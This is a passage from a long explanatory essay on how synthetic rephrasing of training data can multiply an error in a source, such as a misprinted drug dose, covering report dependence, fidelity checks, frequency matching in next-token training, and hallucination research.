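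The method that allowed for the shared memo still fell short of 95% because the model made similar mistakes each time it read the same memo. The correlation between these reading errors was about 0.72. If the errors had been independent, 32 reports on one memo would count as about 2.8 independent reports under the formula, but with this correlation they count as about 1.2. Errors introduced during expansion tend to be scattered, as noted earlier, but a single rewriter that misreads a table once may well misread it the same way in many documents.

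### Yes-or-no claims

The Gaussian formula suits quantities that reports can get slightly wrong. A misprinted dose is different because a document either repeats it or doesn't, and averaging 5 mg and 50 mg would give a dose that nobody recommended. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) gives an exact model for such claims and uses it to test how well language models combine reports.

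In Shao and colleagues' setup, the truth is either 0 or 1. Each of two sources holds a value that has some probability of matching the truth, independently of the other source, and sends out three reports. Each report gives its source's value but has a fixed probability of flipping to the opposite one. Shao and colleagues hold the reliability of a single report at 65% and vary the dependence, which is the correlation between whether one report is right and whether another from the same source is right.

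When dependence is 0, the source is always right and all errors arise in the reports, so three agreeing reports provide as much evidence as three independent ones. When dependence is 1, the reports are perfect copies of the source, and all errors come from it.

A dependence of 0.3 corresponds to a source that is right about 75% of the time and reports that flip about 20% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a single report that says 1 multiplies the odds on 1 by 0.65/0.35, or 1.86. Three independent ones would multiply them by 6.4. Three agreeing reports from one source multiply them by only 2.87. On the log scale that is 1.702 times the effect of one report. The table gives the values at all four levels, with the Gaussian formula for comparison:

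| Dependence | Second report adds | Third report adds | Three agreeing reports are worth | Gaussian formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 3.000 | 3.000 |
| 0.3 | 0.527 | 0.176 | 1.702 | 1.875 |
| 0.6 | 0.243 | 0.031 | 1.274 | 1.364 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The two models give similar results for three reports but diverge as the number grows. At a dependence of 0.3, a set of reports can be worth up to 3.3 independent ones under the Gaussian formula. In the binary model, even an unlimited number of agreeing reports from one source would be worth less than 1.8. A few agreeing reports are enough to show what the source says, and after that the only doubt is whether the source is right. The 100 rewrites of the dosing page are an extreme case, because one or two of them are enough to establish what the manual says.

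Reports from the same source need a discount for dependence only when they all agree. If two reports give 1 and the third gives 0, the 0 cancels one of the 1s, so the source is worth exactly one report at every level of dependence below 1.

Counting each source once is therefore a good rule for copies, but it wastes evidence when reports are only partly dependent. Shao and colleagues measure the resulting error as the average squared distance from the correct probability. If a reader keeps only the first report from each source, the error is 0.0447 at zero dependence and falls to zero at a dependence of 1. If the reader counts every report in full, the error is zero at zero dependence and 0.0296 at a dependence of 1. Full counting is still more accurate at a dependence of 0.3, but counting once is more accurate at 0.6.

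Another way to count each source once is to take the majority value of its three reports. The loss is then only 0.0052 at a dependence of 0.3 and 0.0012 at 0.6, less than under either of the other rules. For expansion, this suggests comparing a page's descendants before reducing them to a single vote, since the first one may contain an error introduced during expansion.

### Followers who would repeat anything

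Philosophers reached similar conclusions by asking how a layperson should choose between experts who disagree. Alvin Goldman argued in 2001 that siding with the larger group can be a mistake, using the example of a guru whose followers accept everything he says. His argument, which Alves and Posselt reconstruct in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, is another application of the likelihood ratio.

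Let X be the guru's belief in a claim and Y a follower's belief in it. The likelihood ratio for both beliefs together is the ratio for X alone multiplied by

P(Y | X, claim true) / P(Y | X, claim false).

A blind follower believes whatever the guru believes, so both probabilities are 1 and the follower's agreement adds no evidence. The same is true of someone who goes along with the guru 80% of the time, regardless of whether the guru is right, because the fraction is then 0.8/0.8, which is still 1. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. A follower adds evidence only if he is more likely to agree with the guru when the guru is right than when the guru is wrong.

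Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, replies that the formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption and that the principle behind it is not true in general. He argues that followers may be good judges of whom to follow. Suppose a forecaster predicts a cold day and several sensible neighbors believe it only because the forecaster said so. They may know nothing about weather, but if they have watched this forecaster for years, their trust is evidence that the forecaster is reliable. A newcomer who learns of their trust has reason to be more confident that the day will be cold.

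Jennifer Lackey's 2013 objection concerns what "dependent" means. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* explains it with a logic exam in which Anna and Beth give different answers and Chad copies Beth's. Lackey distinguishes two ways Chad could have depended on Beth. If his dependence was autonomous, he considered whether Beth was reliable, watched for signs that she was wrong and compared her answer with what he already knew, so his agreement is some evidence that she is right.

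If he repeated Beth's view uncritically, his agreement is worthless as evidence, but Lackey thinks this is because he formed his belief irrationally and so isn't Beth's equal as a source. Either way, Lackey argues, we don't need a principle that dependent beliefs add nothing.

Barnett defends the principle with a case in which everyone is rational and nobody copies anyone else. Millions of people judge the sex of chickens by how they strut. The method is right 90% of the time, and Barnett assumes that nobody can misapply it. They all say that a particular chicken is male. Dawn, who uses an equally reliable method based on head movements, says it is female. The millions of verdicts together should count for no more than Dawn's, because anyone who knew one strut-watcher's verdict could have predicted all the others. For Barnett, one belief depends completely on another if a well-informed observer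 could have predicted the first with certainty from the second.

This account seems better, and it keeps what is right in both objections. If the newcomer doesn't yet know whether the neighbors trust the forecaster, their agreement isn't predictable, so it can carry information. Once the newcomer knows that they trust the forecaster, hearing them repeat the forecast adds no more information. Barnett makes the same point about Chad, whose favorable opinion of Beth would be just as useful if he had missed the exam and never copied her answer.

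Even an unpredictable report can add no evidence. Barnett describes a version in which Chad rolls a die, copies Beth's answer unless he rolls a six, and writes the opposite if he does. Nobody can predict his answer with certainty, and he is right more often than not, but someone who already knows Beth's answer learns only about the die from his. Random variation, including a rewriter's random slips, makes reports look less alike without adding evidence.

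### What a rewriter's agreement is worth

The same likelihood ratio applies to a rewriter. Let c be the probability that it would alter or reject the manual's dose if the dose were false, and f the probability that it would do so if the dose were true. When the rewriter leaves the dose alone, the odds on the dose change by a factor of

(1 − f)/(1 − c).

If c = f, the factor is 1 and the rewrite adds nothing. A rewriter that catches half of all false doses and never changes a true one has a factor of 2, which raises the reader's odds from 19 to 1 to 38 to 1, or about 97.4%. A rewriter can raise the odds only if it has information about doses that isn't on the page. Bara points out that if models told only to paraphrase correct or supplement the text from what they learned in training, their parameters are a further source of evidence.

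Repeated rewrites can add to this evidence, but only up to a limit. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the rewriter has learned the true dose, and that if it has, it corrects a wrong figure in one document out of ten. A single rewrite that keeps the figure then adds little evidence, a factor of about 1.05. If 100 rewrites all keep it, the reader can be almost sure that the rewriter has no contrary knowledge, and the factor rises to about 2. Generating more documents can't raise it above 2, because they all draw on the same knowledge.

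For most expansion pipelines the factor is probably close to 1. Developers want the rewriter to keep to the source, and the more faithfully it does so, the less evidence its agreement provides that the source is right. Expansion is also most useful for specialized material that models haven't learned well, where a rewriter is least able to detect a mistake. And if the rewriter did learn the dose in pretraining, it may have learned it from the same manual, in which case its agreement isn't independent evidence.

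A second rewriter from another company would help only if it might notice errors that the first one misses. Two models that learned about the drug from the same web pages can agree on the same error without copying from each other.

Coady's argument applies more naturally to the developer. The developer chose this manual over others, perhaps because doctors trust it, and that choice is some evidence that its doses are right. But the developer made the choice only once, so it should raise the estimate of the manual's reliability by the same amount, such as from 95% to 97%, whether the developer then generates one document or 100.

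### People double count too

Experiments suggest that people often miss these distinctions, even when they have the information they need. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, paid participants to estimate an unknown number from noisy but unbiased signals generated by four computers, A to D. Some participants received the four signals themselves. Others received A's signal and three reports, each the average of A's signal and one of the other three. They knew how the reports were calculated, so they could recover each missing signal by doubling a report and subtracting A's signal.

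In both conditions, the best estimate is the average of the four original signals. If A's signal is 200 and the others are all 100, the best estimate is 125. The second group would see 200, 150, 150 and 150. Averaging those figures gives 162.5, which puts a weight of 62.5% on A's signal instead of 25%.

Many participants neglected the overlap, so their estimates depended too much on the signal they had received several times, although others handled it correctly. Those who neglected it mostly had the mathematical skills to solve the problem but had trouble noticing the correlation and thinking it through. Drawing participants' attention to the underlying signals changed their estimates substantially.

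In *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019), Yousif, Aboody and Keil studied written sources, which are closer to the dosing example. Across four experiments, participants were as confident in a conclusion when the sources that agreed on it all relied on a single primary source as when they drew on several independent ones. This was true even right after participants had said that a consensus based on independent sources was more believable.

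Equal confidence could mean that people gave the repeated source too much weight or that they gave the independent sources too little, perhaps because they suspected those sources relied on the same data. Enke and Zimmermann's design avoids this ambiguity because the task had a correct answer and participants knew exactly how the reports overlapped.

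## What happens to an error during expansion

So far the rewriter has copied the manual's dose 100 times. Real pipelines also select sources, cut them up, generate several kinds of text, filter the results and mix them with other data. The effect of these steps on an error depends on whether it was inherited or introduced, and on whether the source hedged the claim with a word such as "probably".

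SYNTH is the most useful pipeline to follow, because its developers (the company PleIAs and several universities) trained models on its output alone. It turns about 80 million tokens of seed text into almost 80 billion, in eight languages. Other developers use similar methods alongside ordinary data. *It's All Training* lists MiniMax, Kimi and NVIDIA among those whose recent models rely on some form of synthetic rephrasing.

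### Choosing the seeds

Most of SYNTH's seeds come from Wikipedia's "vital articles", the roughly 50,000 that volunteer editors consider most important. The developers added 8,698 articles, mainly on law, medicine and chemistry, after tests during development showed gaps. They also used 3,727 pages from Wikibooks, mostly about cooking, and 130 other documents. They chose these sources for importance and coverage, which are poor guides to whether a particular number is right.

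Automatic quality scores don't help much in catching errors either. One classifier the developers used rates the educational value of a text from 0 to 5. It gave SYNTH an average of 2.23, compared with 1.21 for FineWeb, a collection of filtered web pages. The classifier scores each document on its own, so a handout with the wrong dose would probably score as well as one with the right dose.

Errors in Wikipedia are hard to count directly, so Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, looked for contradictions. They drew 700 single facts at random from the English edition and had a language-model system called CLAIRE search the rest of the encyclopedia for evidence against each one. CLAIRE flagged 44 facts, and people confirmed 23 of them, or 3.3% of the sample (99% confidence interval 1.6% to 5.0%).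 In one contradiction, an article says a French nobleman received a title in 1515, but a table in another article dates the title's creation to 1492, the year he was born.

The 3.3% measures contradictions rather than errors. The error rate could be lower, because the sampled statement in a contradictory pair may be the correct one. It could also be higher, because CLAIRE misses some contradictions and the figure excludes errors that no other article contradicts.

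Semnani and colleagues also collected 331 contradictions from the vital articles, the same list that supplies most of SYNTH's seeds. Of these, 54.7% were numerical, and 42% of the numerical ones were off by one, often in a date or year. A rewriter is likely to miss such an error, because a sentence with the wrong year reads as well as one with the right year.

Developers could search their seeds for contradictions before expanding them. The best fully automatic system in the study had an AUROC of 75.1%, meaning it scored a contradicted fact as more suspicious than a consistent one about three times in four, compared with half the time for random guessing. That isn't good enough to delete facts without human review, but eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7% more contradictions per hour with the CLAIRE software than without it. This sort of review seems affordable for a single manual.

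### Cutting sources into pieces

SYNTH uses every section of the 10,000 most important articles, but only the opening summary of the other 40,000 or so vital articles. It then generates 100 queries from each section or summary. Writers tend to leave conditions and exceptions out of summaries, so relying on them probably favors unqualified statements even before rewriting. If a summary gets something wrong that a later section gets right, the rewriter may receive only the wrong version.

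*AFCS* (atomic-fact-conditioned synthesis), a method from Tencent, splits sources into much smaller pieces (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had a model extract 312.7 million single facts from about 6.7 million Wikipedia articles, then generated training text from the facts they kept. Each fact is stored as a record with a subject, a predicate, a value and the exact words that support it. The dosing page would produce a record such as "drug; daily dose; 50 mg", with the table row as its support.

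AFCS is designed to keep details that ordinary rewriting leaves out. Two methods that rewrite whole passages, WRAP and Nemotron-CC, kept 73.0% and 77.0% of the facts in their sources, while AFCS kept 85.1%. For articles with at least 100 facts, the figures were 61.2%, 66.5% and 82.5%. Passage rewriting tends to lose table rows, minor names and exact dates, so it might happen to drop a misprint in a long table of doses. AFCS is more likely to keep the misprint, because a method that keeps more obscure details also keeps more of the errors among them.

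Extraction can introduce errors too. In a check of 500 articles, 94.1% of the extracted facts were correct and verifiable in the source. At that rate, about 18 million of the 312.7 million extracted facts would be wrong or unverifiable, although a later check should remove some of them. An extraction error is worse than an error in one generated document because, like an error inherited from the source, it can be repeated in every document generated from the faulty record.

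The extraction instructions also affect qualifiers. Under the prompt for numbers, the model should prefer exact values and "skip approximate or vague numbers", so a manual that gave "about 5 mg" might yield no record, while the misprinted "50 mg" would yield one. Hedges in prose can survive extraction. One extracted fact is that the researcher Edzard Ernst wrote that an alternative therapy "did not appear to have evidence published for its efficacy", which keeps both the attribution and the caution.

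Even if every document were faithful to the source, the expanded collection would be more definite than the source, because expansion multiplies exact claims but not vague ones. The size of this effect is unclear. Wang and colleagues report coverage separately for list entries, minor entities and exact dates, but not for claims that the source hedged.

### Writing the new documents

The simplest instruction is to paraphrase. EntiGraph, the method behind the expansion from 1.3 million to 455 million tokens described earlier, instead has GPT-4 list the important people, places and concepts in a document and then write about how pairs and triples of them are related. If the dosing page contained 20 such entities, the drug would appear in 19 pairs and 171 triples, and any of the resulting texts might repeat its dose.

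Yang (2026), in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, suggests that synthetic expansion works because it fills in connections. If a source links A to B and B to C, EntiGraph can write about A and C, which the source never connects directly. Errors chain in the same way. If a manual wrongly gives a dose of 50 mg a day and lists 10 mg tablets, a rewriter can validly deduce five tablets a day and 150 tablets for a 30-day supply, though neither figure is in the manual. A reader who doubted the dose and checked it against the tablet count would find that they agree.

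The knowledge the student model gains this way seems to come mainly from the source. When Yang replaced GPT-4 with a much weaker rewriter, Llama 3.1 8B, the student's accuracy on questions about the books started lower but improved at the same rate with more synthetic text. A weak rewriter is therefore enough to teach a model the contents of a book, including its mistakes.

To measure the errors that expansion introduces, Yang's team labeled 150 sentences sampled from the EntiGraph text. They set aside about 53% as subjective, such as interpretations of a story. The source supported 94.4% of the remaining 70 or so (95% confidence interval 88.9% to 98.6%). If sentences average 25 tokens, the whole collection would contain roughly half a million unsupported factual sentences. Yang expects more hallucination with harder material, such as research papers, because the articles and stories in this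 test were fairly simple.

Active Reading, a method by Lin and colleagues, lets the model choose how to study a document. Wang and colleagues list paraphrasing, linking pieces of knowledge, active recall and analogy among the methods it uses. Analogies and links give a model more room to add material than paraphrases do. *It's All Training* argues that EntiGraph can introduce claims absent from the source and that Active Reading has no explicit fact-checking step. This is a competitor's assessment, but the EntiGraph sample supports the first point.

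The method in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* keeps least to its source. A 3-billion-parameter model learns from pairs of related web pages, and then writes a new page related to a given one, with no instruction to preserve its facts. The table gives the error rates behind the comparison mentioned earlier, as judged by a language model:

| Documents | With a factual error | With an error, among those the judge could assess |
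|---|---|---|
| Real web text | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Synthetic, from 10 billion seed tokens | 15.1% | 23.0% |
| Synthetic, from 50 billion seed tokens | 8.7% | 12.7% |

The judge could not assess about a third of the documents in each group because they consisted of opinion or personal matters. The errors it found were often inventions. In one generated article, Chelsea was about to sell the footballer Cesc Fàbregas to Arsenal, a transfer that never happened.

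The measured error rate for real text is probably too low. If 1% of facts were wrong, a document with 20 facts would have an 18% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.99²⁰). A judge that finds errors in under 3% of documents is probably missing subtle ones, and it will certainly miss any false claim that it also believes. The comparison between real and synthetic documents is more reliable than the rates themselves.

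SYNTH stays closer to its seeds. A version of Google's Gemma 3 12B, trained on examples from Gemini 2.5 Pro, writes a query about each piece of text. Random settings control the type of question, its difficulty, the kind of user, the language and the style. A separately trained model then answers the query, given the seed passage and the most similar passage the system can find. If the second passage gave the correct dose, the model might detect the conflict, but the developers included that passage for variety rather than as a check.

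Another setting determines whether the model should answer confidently, as in 80% of cases, or refuse, correct the user or hedge, as in the other 20%. (The model also marks its certainty as it reasons, as discussed later.) This usefully teaches a model that it doesn't have to answer everything, but the setting is random, so it doesn't depend on how doubtful the fact is. It could even make an inherited error worse. If a generated user assumes that the dose is 5 mg, a model that relies on the faulty page will correct the user to 50 mg. SYNTH also includes multiple-choice questions, in which the true dose could be one of the options marked wrong.

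About a fifth of SYNTH is in languages other than English, although English seeds shaped it. An error from an English article can therefore appear in French or German text, even if French and German sources have the fact right.

### Checking against the source

Developers can test whether a new document agrees with its source before they train on it. This is a test of fidelity. It measures truth only when the source is right, as the four possible cases show for a drug whose correct dose is 5 mg:

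| Dose in the source | Dose in the rewrite | Fidelity check | Rewrite is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mg | 5 mg | Passes | Yes |
| 5 mg | 50 mg | Fails | No |
| 50 mg | 50 mg | Passes | No |
| 50 mg | 5 mg | Fails | Yes |

As well as passing inherited errors, the check rejects a rewriter that has corrected one.

Suppose that 2% of the manual's doses are wrong, and that the rewriter introduces an error into 5.6% of the correct ones, the rate of unsupported sentences in Yang's sample. About 7.5% of the rewritten doses will then be wrong, and roughly a quarter of those errors will come from the manual. A fidelity check that removes 90% of the introduced errors lowers the error rate to about 2.7%, but more than three-quarters of the remaining errors will come from the manual.

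The AFCS prompt instructs the verifying model to use "only the provided context" when deciding whether a passage supports a fact. This rule is sensible because a verifier that relied on its own knowledge might reject obscure true facts. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may amplify what is in the source, and that they do no fact-checking beyond this step and Wikipedia's own editing.

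The check may also miss some introduced errors, because the same model extracts the facts, verifies them and writes the new text. A model that misreads a table during extraction may misread it again during verification. Removing the check lowered scores on four question-answering benchmarks by only 0.03 to 0.22 percentage points. Either there were few unsupported facts to remove or few of the benchmark questions covered them.

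Even a perfect fidelity check can give different results depending on which page it uses. FEVEROUS is a collection of claims labeled supported or refuted by Wikipedia. Semnani and colleagues found that 7.3% of the claims labeled supported conflict with something elsewhere in Wikipedia, so a checker who started from another article could have labeled them refuted.

The SYNTH developers' test of factual precision, described earlier, is also a fidelity check. They questioned each finished model on 500 subjects from the seed articles. Precision is the share of claims that the original article supports, counting only claims it either supports or contradicts.

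The SYNTH model with about 600 million parameters had a precision of 79.3%. Qwen3-0.6B, a model of similar size trained on more than 200 times as many tokens, had 65.7%, and the much larger Phi-4-mini had 77.4%. SYNTH's largest model reached 81.7%, slightly below two comparable models trained on web text (82.6% and 82.9%), but it did better than both on a stricter score that also penalizes claims the article doesn't settle.

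These are strong results for small models with little training data, but the score is a biased measure of truth. If one in 50 statements in the articles were wrong, a model that had memorized every error could score 100%, while a model that always gave the true answer would score 98%. That two-point difference is about the same as the gap between the 600-million-parameter SYNTH model and Phi-4-mini.

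The developers also tested their largest model on 600 good-quality Wikipedia articles outside the seed set. It declined to answer for about 67% of these subjects, compared with 20% of the seed subjects, and its precision fell from 82% to 62%. They conclude that the score reflects what the model has learned, which seems right. For the same reason, a high score on the seed articles is evidence that the model has probably learned their errors too.

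An experiment with telecommunications text is closer to the dosing manual. The developers expanded about 93 million tokens, mostly technical standards, into 460 million and trained the 600-million-parameter model on the result. Its factual score on the standards rose from 21.5% to 38.8%. This kind of score makes more sense for a technical standard than for a dosing manual, because the standard itself defines what is correct, whereas a dose printed in a manual can be wrong.

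### Mixing with other data

Suppose the training data contains the manual's wrong dose once and the correct dose four times, in four other sources. Expansion changes the balance only if the developer expands some sources more than others:

| What the developer expands 100 times | Wrong statements | Correct statements | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| Only the faulty manual | 101 | 4 | 96% |
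| All five sources | 101 | 404 | 20% |
| Only one of the correct sources | 1 | 104 | 1% |

Expansion doesn't change the manual's error rate. If 10 of its 500 doses are wrong, then 1,010 of the 50,500 statements after expansion are wrong, which is still 2%. But the wrong figure's share of all statements about this drug rises. A developer who audits a sample of the expanded text will find a reassuring 2% error rate and have no sign that, for ten drugs, the correct dose now appears in only a tiny share of the statements.

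More generally, if w sources are wrong and c are correct, and the developer adds k rewrites of each wrong source and m of each correct one, the wrong share is

w(1 + k) / [w(1 + k) + c(1 + m)].

When one source gives the wrong dose and four give the correct one, four rewrites of the wrong source alone are enough to put the wrong dose in the majority, by five statements to four.

A fidelity check can increase the share of wrong statements. Suppose the rewriter learned the true dose in pretraining and corrects the manual in 10 of the 100 documents. There are then 91 wrong statements and 14 correct ones. If the check rejects those 10 corrections for disagreeing with the source, only 4 correct statements remain, and the wrong share rises from 87% to 96%.

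The last row of the table shows why expansion is useful. A respected manual is right about most drugs, and for those its rewrites will outnumber mistakes elsewhere in the data. If the manual is more reliable than the other text, expanding it makes the training data more accurate on average. Expansion does harm on the few entries where the manual is wrong and other sources are right.

The final counts also depend on how a developer samples the data. Yang trained on the EntiGraph text twice, so 100 rewrites would give 200 exposures. A developer who used only one rewrite in ten would get 11 wrong statements against 4 correct ones. In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, synthetic text made up 37.5% of the smaller training run, and the model saw each real document about 12.5 times. Repeating the real documents would also raise the count of a correct statement if one of them contained it.

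SYNTH and AFCS treat contradictions within Wikipedia very differently because they use different seed articles. AFCS draws on about 6.7 million articles, so it will usually expand both sides of a contradiction and roughly preserve the ratio of wrong statements to correct ones. SYNTH uses fewer than 1% as many articles, and its models train on nothing else. If a seed article is wrong and the correct statement is in an article outside the seed set, wrong statements outnumber correct ones 100 to 0 in the training data.

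The effect of the count depends on how much other text there is about a subject. AFCS training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 25.1% to 38.2% on subjects whose pages get fewer than 100 views a month. On subjects with more than 10,000 views, accuracy fell from 50.6% to 49.9%. Expansion therefore had the most influence on obscure subjects, which are likely to have fewer than four correct sources to counter a wrong one.

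## How training turns repetition into confidence

After a developer expands only the faulty manual, 96% of the statements about the drug's dose are wrong. A model trained on them should give the wrong dose a probability of roughly 96%, because next-token training teaches a model to match the frequencies in its data. If no other source mentions the dose, every statement about it is wrong even without expansion, but repetition still helps the model learn and recall the wrong figure.

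### Why next-token training tracks frequency

Suppose that one context, such as "the daily dose is", occurs n + m times in the training data. Answer A follows it n times and answer B follows it m times. If the model gives A probability p and B probability 1 − p, these passages add

−n log p − m log(1 − p)

to the loss. The slope of this expression is −n/p + m/(1 − p), which is zero when

p = n/(n + m).

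The model could reduce its loss by moving probability to A if p were any lower, or back to B if p were any higher.

The result extends to any number of contexts and answers. Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, splits the loss into the entropy of the data, which training can't change, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the observed frequencies. The loss is lowest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when the two match after every context. A lemma in *LLM Biases* (2026) gives the same optimum.

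In the earlier example with four correct sources, the best probability for 50 mg therefore rises from 1/5 (20%) before expansion to 101/105 (96%) after it.

If the five sources are independent manuals, each right 95% of the time, the evidence favors 5 mg by 19³, or 6,859, to 1, with or without the rewrites. Frequency matching therefore gives 50 mg too much probability even before expansion. After expansion, with 101 documents against 4, the model gives odds of about 25 to 1 in favor of 50 mg. This is still much less extreme than the 19⁹⁷ to 1 that would result from treating every document as independent evidence.

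The 96% correctly estimates how often documents in this training set give the dose as 50 mg, not how likely that dose is to be medically correct. The loss depends only on how well the model predicts text, so training does not directly push the model to distinguish the two.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that a context repeats exactly, but varied rewrites seldom share a long run of words. The model has to generalize across a handout, a table and a quiz question, and how it generalizes determines which frequencies affect its answer. If the four correct sources are journal articles and most of the rewrites are questions and answers, a user's question will look more like the rewrites. The model could then favor the wrong dose by even more than 101 to 4.

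Prior knowledge matters most in finetuning. The model starts with whatever it learned about the drug in pretraining, and a short run may end long before the loss reaches its minimum.

Very small models can fail to reach the minimum because they lack capacity. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained some models on mathematics problems with only correct solutions, then compared the probability of the correct answer with that of about 17 plausible wrong ones. A model with 86 million parameters put 99.7% of their combined probability on the correct answer, but one with 3.5 million put only 64.1% on it.

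Later training changes the probabilities again. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 calibration tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that base models' calibration hardly depended on size. In the Mistral 7B family, they found that the base model and a version finetuned on example responses were fairly well calibrated. A version also trained with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses, was much worse. Next-token loss penalizes a model for assigning the wrong probabilities, but preference training doesn't.

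Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the usual benchmarks also encourage bluffing. Most of them award a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never lowers the score. Under that scoring, an assistant that is 55% sure of 50 mg should state it. Kalai and colleagues propose telling models to answer only if their confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. With a threshold of 90%, the deduction would be nine points. This could stop the assistant from answering when it is 55% confident, but not when it is 96% confident.

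Later training can also correct some errors that a model copied from its data, such as common misconceptions. It seems less likely to correct a single wrong dose copied from a specialized manual, because someone has to know about an error to train against it.

### Scattered errors and one consistent error

With frequency matching, a consistent error is more likely than scattered ones to make the model confidently wrong. Suppose 60 of 100 documents give a wrong dose. If those errors are spread evenly over 20 different doses, the model gives each wrong dose a probability of 3% and the correct one 40%. Its most likely answer is right, and its low confidence is a useful warning. If all 60 documents give the same wrong dose, the model's most likely answer is wrong, and it is 60% confident in it.

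Krestnikov tested whether models do better than this on contradictory data. The training set contained 5,000 mathematics problems, each solved once correctly and once incorrectly. In one version, every incorrect solution had its own random error. In another, a single false rule produced the errors for all problems of the same type. The main measure was the probability the model gave the correct solution, divided by the total probability it gave that solution and every wrong one the error generator could have produced. A model that only matched frequencies would score 50%.

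With random errors, the 86-million-parameter models scored 59.0%, so they favored the correct solution somewhat more than its frequency justified. With a consistent false rule they scored 48.8%, or 49.3% when all the solutions to a problem were equally long. Larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, showed the same contrast on a similar set of problems:

| Training errors | Share for the correct solution, 86 million parameters | Share, 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters |
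|---|---|---|
| Random | 59.0% | 54.5% to 56.8% |
| One consistent rule | 48.8% | 49.3% to 50.7% |
| Frequency matching | 50% | about 50% |

Correct solutions kept their advantage over random errors even when the errors outnumbered them. With four random errors for each correct solution, the correct one got 36.1%, compared with the 20% that frequency matching predicts. By contrast, when a consistent false rule produced 60% of the solutions, models ranked the false solution above the correct one in 72% of pairs. When it produced 80%, they did so in 90% of pairs. The 72% and 90% figures measure how often the false solution ranked higher, not how confident the models were in it.

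The result for random errors is modest, and the smaller models showed no preference for correct solutions on the main dataset. An earlier version of the paper attributed the effect to models favoring whatever is easiest to compress, but Krestnikov withdrew that explanation after further tests failed to support it. The result for consistent errors had one unexplained exception. When a false rule corrupted only the first multiplication in a solution, the correct solution got 55.6%.

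A false rule in mathematics also differs from a misprint, because a model can apply the rule to new problems but has to memorize the misprinted 50 mg. Krestnikov's test on Wikipedia paragraphs is closer to the misprint. Half of the training text had consistent substitutions, such as "Japan" wherever the original had "France". On new paragraphs, models with up to 86 million parameters preferred the original to the altered version in only 46% to 49% of pairs, so true statements had no advantage over consistent false ones in this test.

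Conflicting statements do at least affect a model's confidence. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) continued the pretraining of four language models on biographies of invented people. For 1,000 of them, two biographies disagreed about one fact, such as which university the person attended. The researchers trained comparison models on the same data with one biography from each conflicting pair removed.

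They then estimated what each model would predict at successive layers, the processing steps between input and output. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, uncertainty fell in both versions until about layer 40. It then kept falling towards zero in the version without conflicts but rose in the version with them. The other three models behaved similarly.

The people were invented, so neither university was correct. The comparison model became confident because nothing in its training data contradicted the remaining biography. The dosing assistant would become confident for the same reason if the faulty manual were its only source for the drug.

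### When nothing contradicts the error

With no competing answer, m is zero and the formula gives a probability of 100%, whether the wrong dose appears in one document or in 101. Expansion changes how close training gets to 100%. Thrampoulidis points out that a model of the usual kind can't give any token a probability of exactly zero, so its probability for the token it has seen can only approach 100% as training continues. One exposure may barely raise that probability, and further exposures can keep raising it.

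A model may see the dose many times and still be unable to use it. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. They then finetuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them on questions about the other half. When each person had only one biography, with its facts in the same order, the models could learn the text word for word and still get almost none of the test questions right. Larger models and longer training didn't help. Accuracy rose sharply when each person had several biographies with different wording or sentence order.

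The researchers found the reason by training simple classifiers to read facts from the models' internal states. When a model had trained on varied biographies, a classifier could recover a person's birthplace or employer from the model's representation of the name alone. Without variation, the model had tied these facts to other words in the biography, so it couldn't recall them from a question containing only the name. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), which uses an adapted version of the biographies, also finds that varied wording is crucial for learning facts instead of just memorizing text.

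An assistant trained on the original dosing page might therefore complete the page's sentence with "50 mg" but fail when a nurse asks how much to give. Expansion ties the figure to the drug's name, so the assistant can give it in answer to almost any question about the dose. Allen-Zhu and Li recommend rewriting rare but important data for this reason.

They also found that mixing questions and answers about some people into pretraining let models answer 86.6% of questions about the remaining people, even with one biography each. Including varied biographies of some people also made it easier to retrieve facts about people who had only one. Expanding other pages may therefore make a doubtful page's contents easier to recall, even if the developer doesn't expand that page but keeps it in the training data.

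### Facts seen only once

If a model hasn't learned the dose well enough to recall it, it may make one up. Kalai and Vempala proved in 2024 that some invention is unavoidable for a calibrated model trained on arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that follow no pattern. Leaving out some small terms, their bound is

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration.

A hallucination here is a plausible but false statement, and the monofact rate is the fraction of facts in the training data that appear exactly once. The proof builds on a result by Alan Turing and I. J. Good that, in a random sample, the share of observations that occur only once is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be new. A calibrated model has to assign about that much probability to facts it hasn't seen, and it can't distinguish the true unseen statements from the false ones.

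Kalai and colleagues extended the result to questions and to models that can answer "I don't know". If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Their theorems assume that all the training data is correct. They discuss copied errors separately, under the heading "garbage in, garbage out", but don't analyze them formally.

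Every dose in the unexpanded manual is a monofact if it appears nowhere else, so the bound suggests that repeating the doses could reduce hallucination. Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the effect of repetition in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 lists, each containing an actor, a co-star, a film and other details. As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to 50%.

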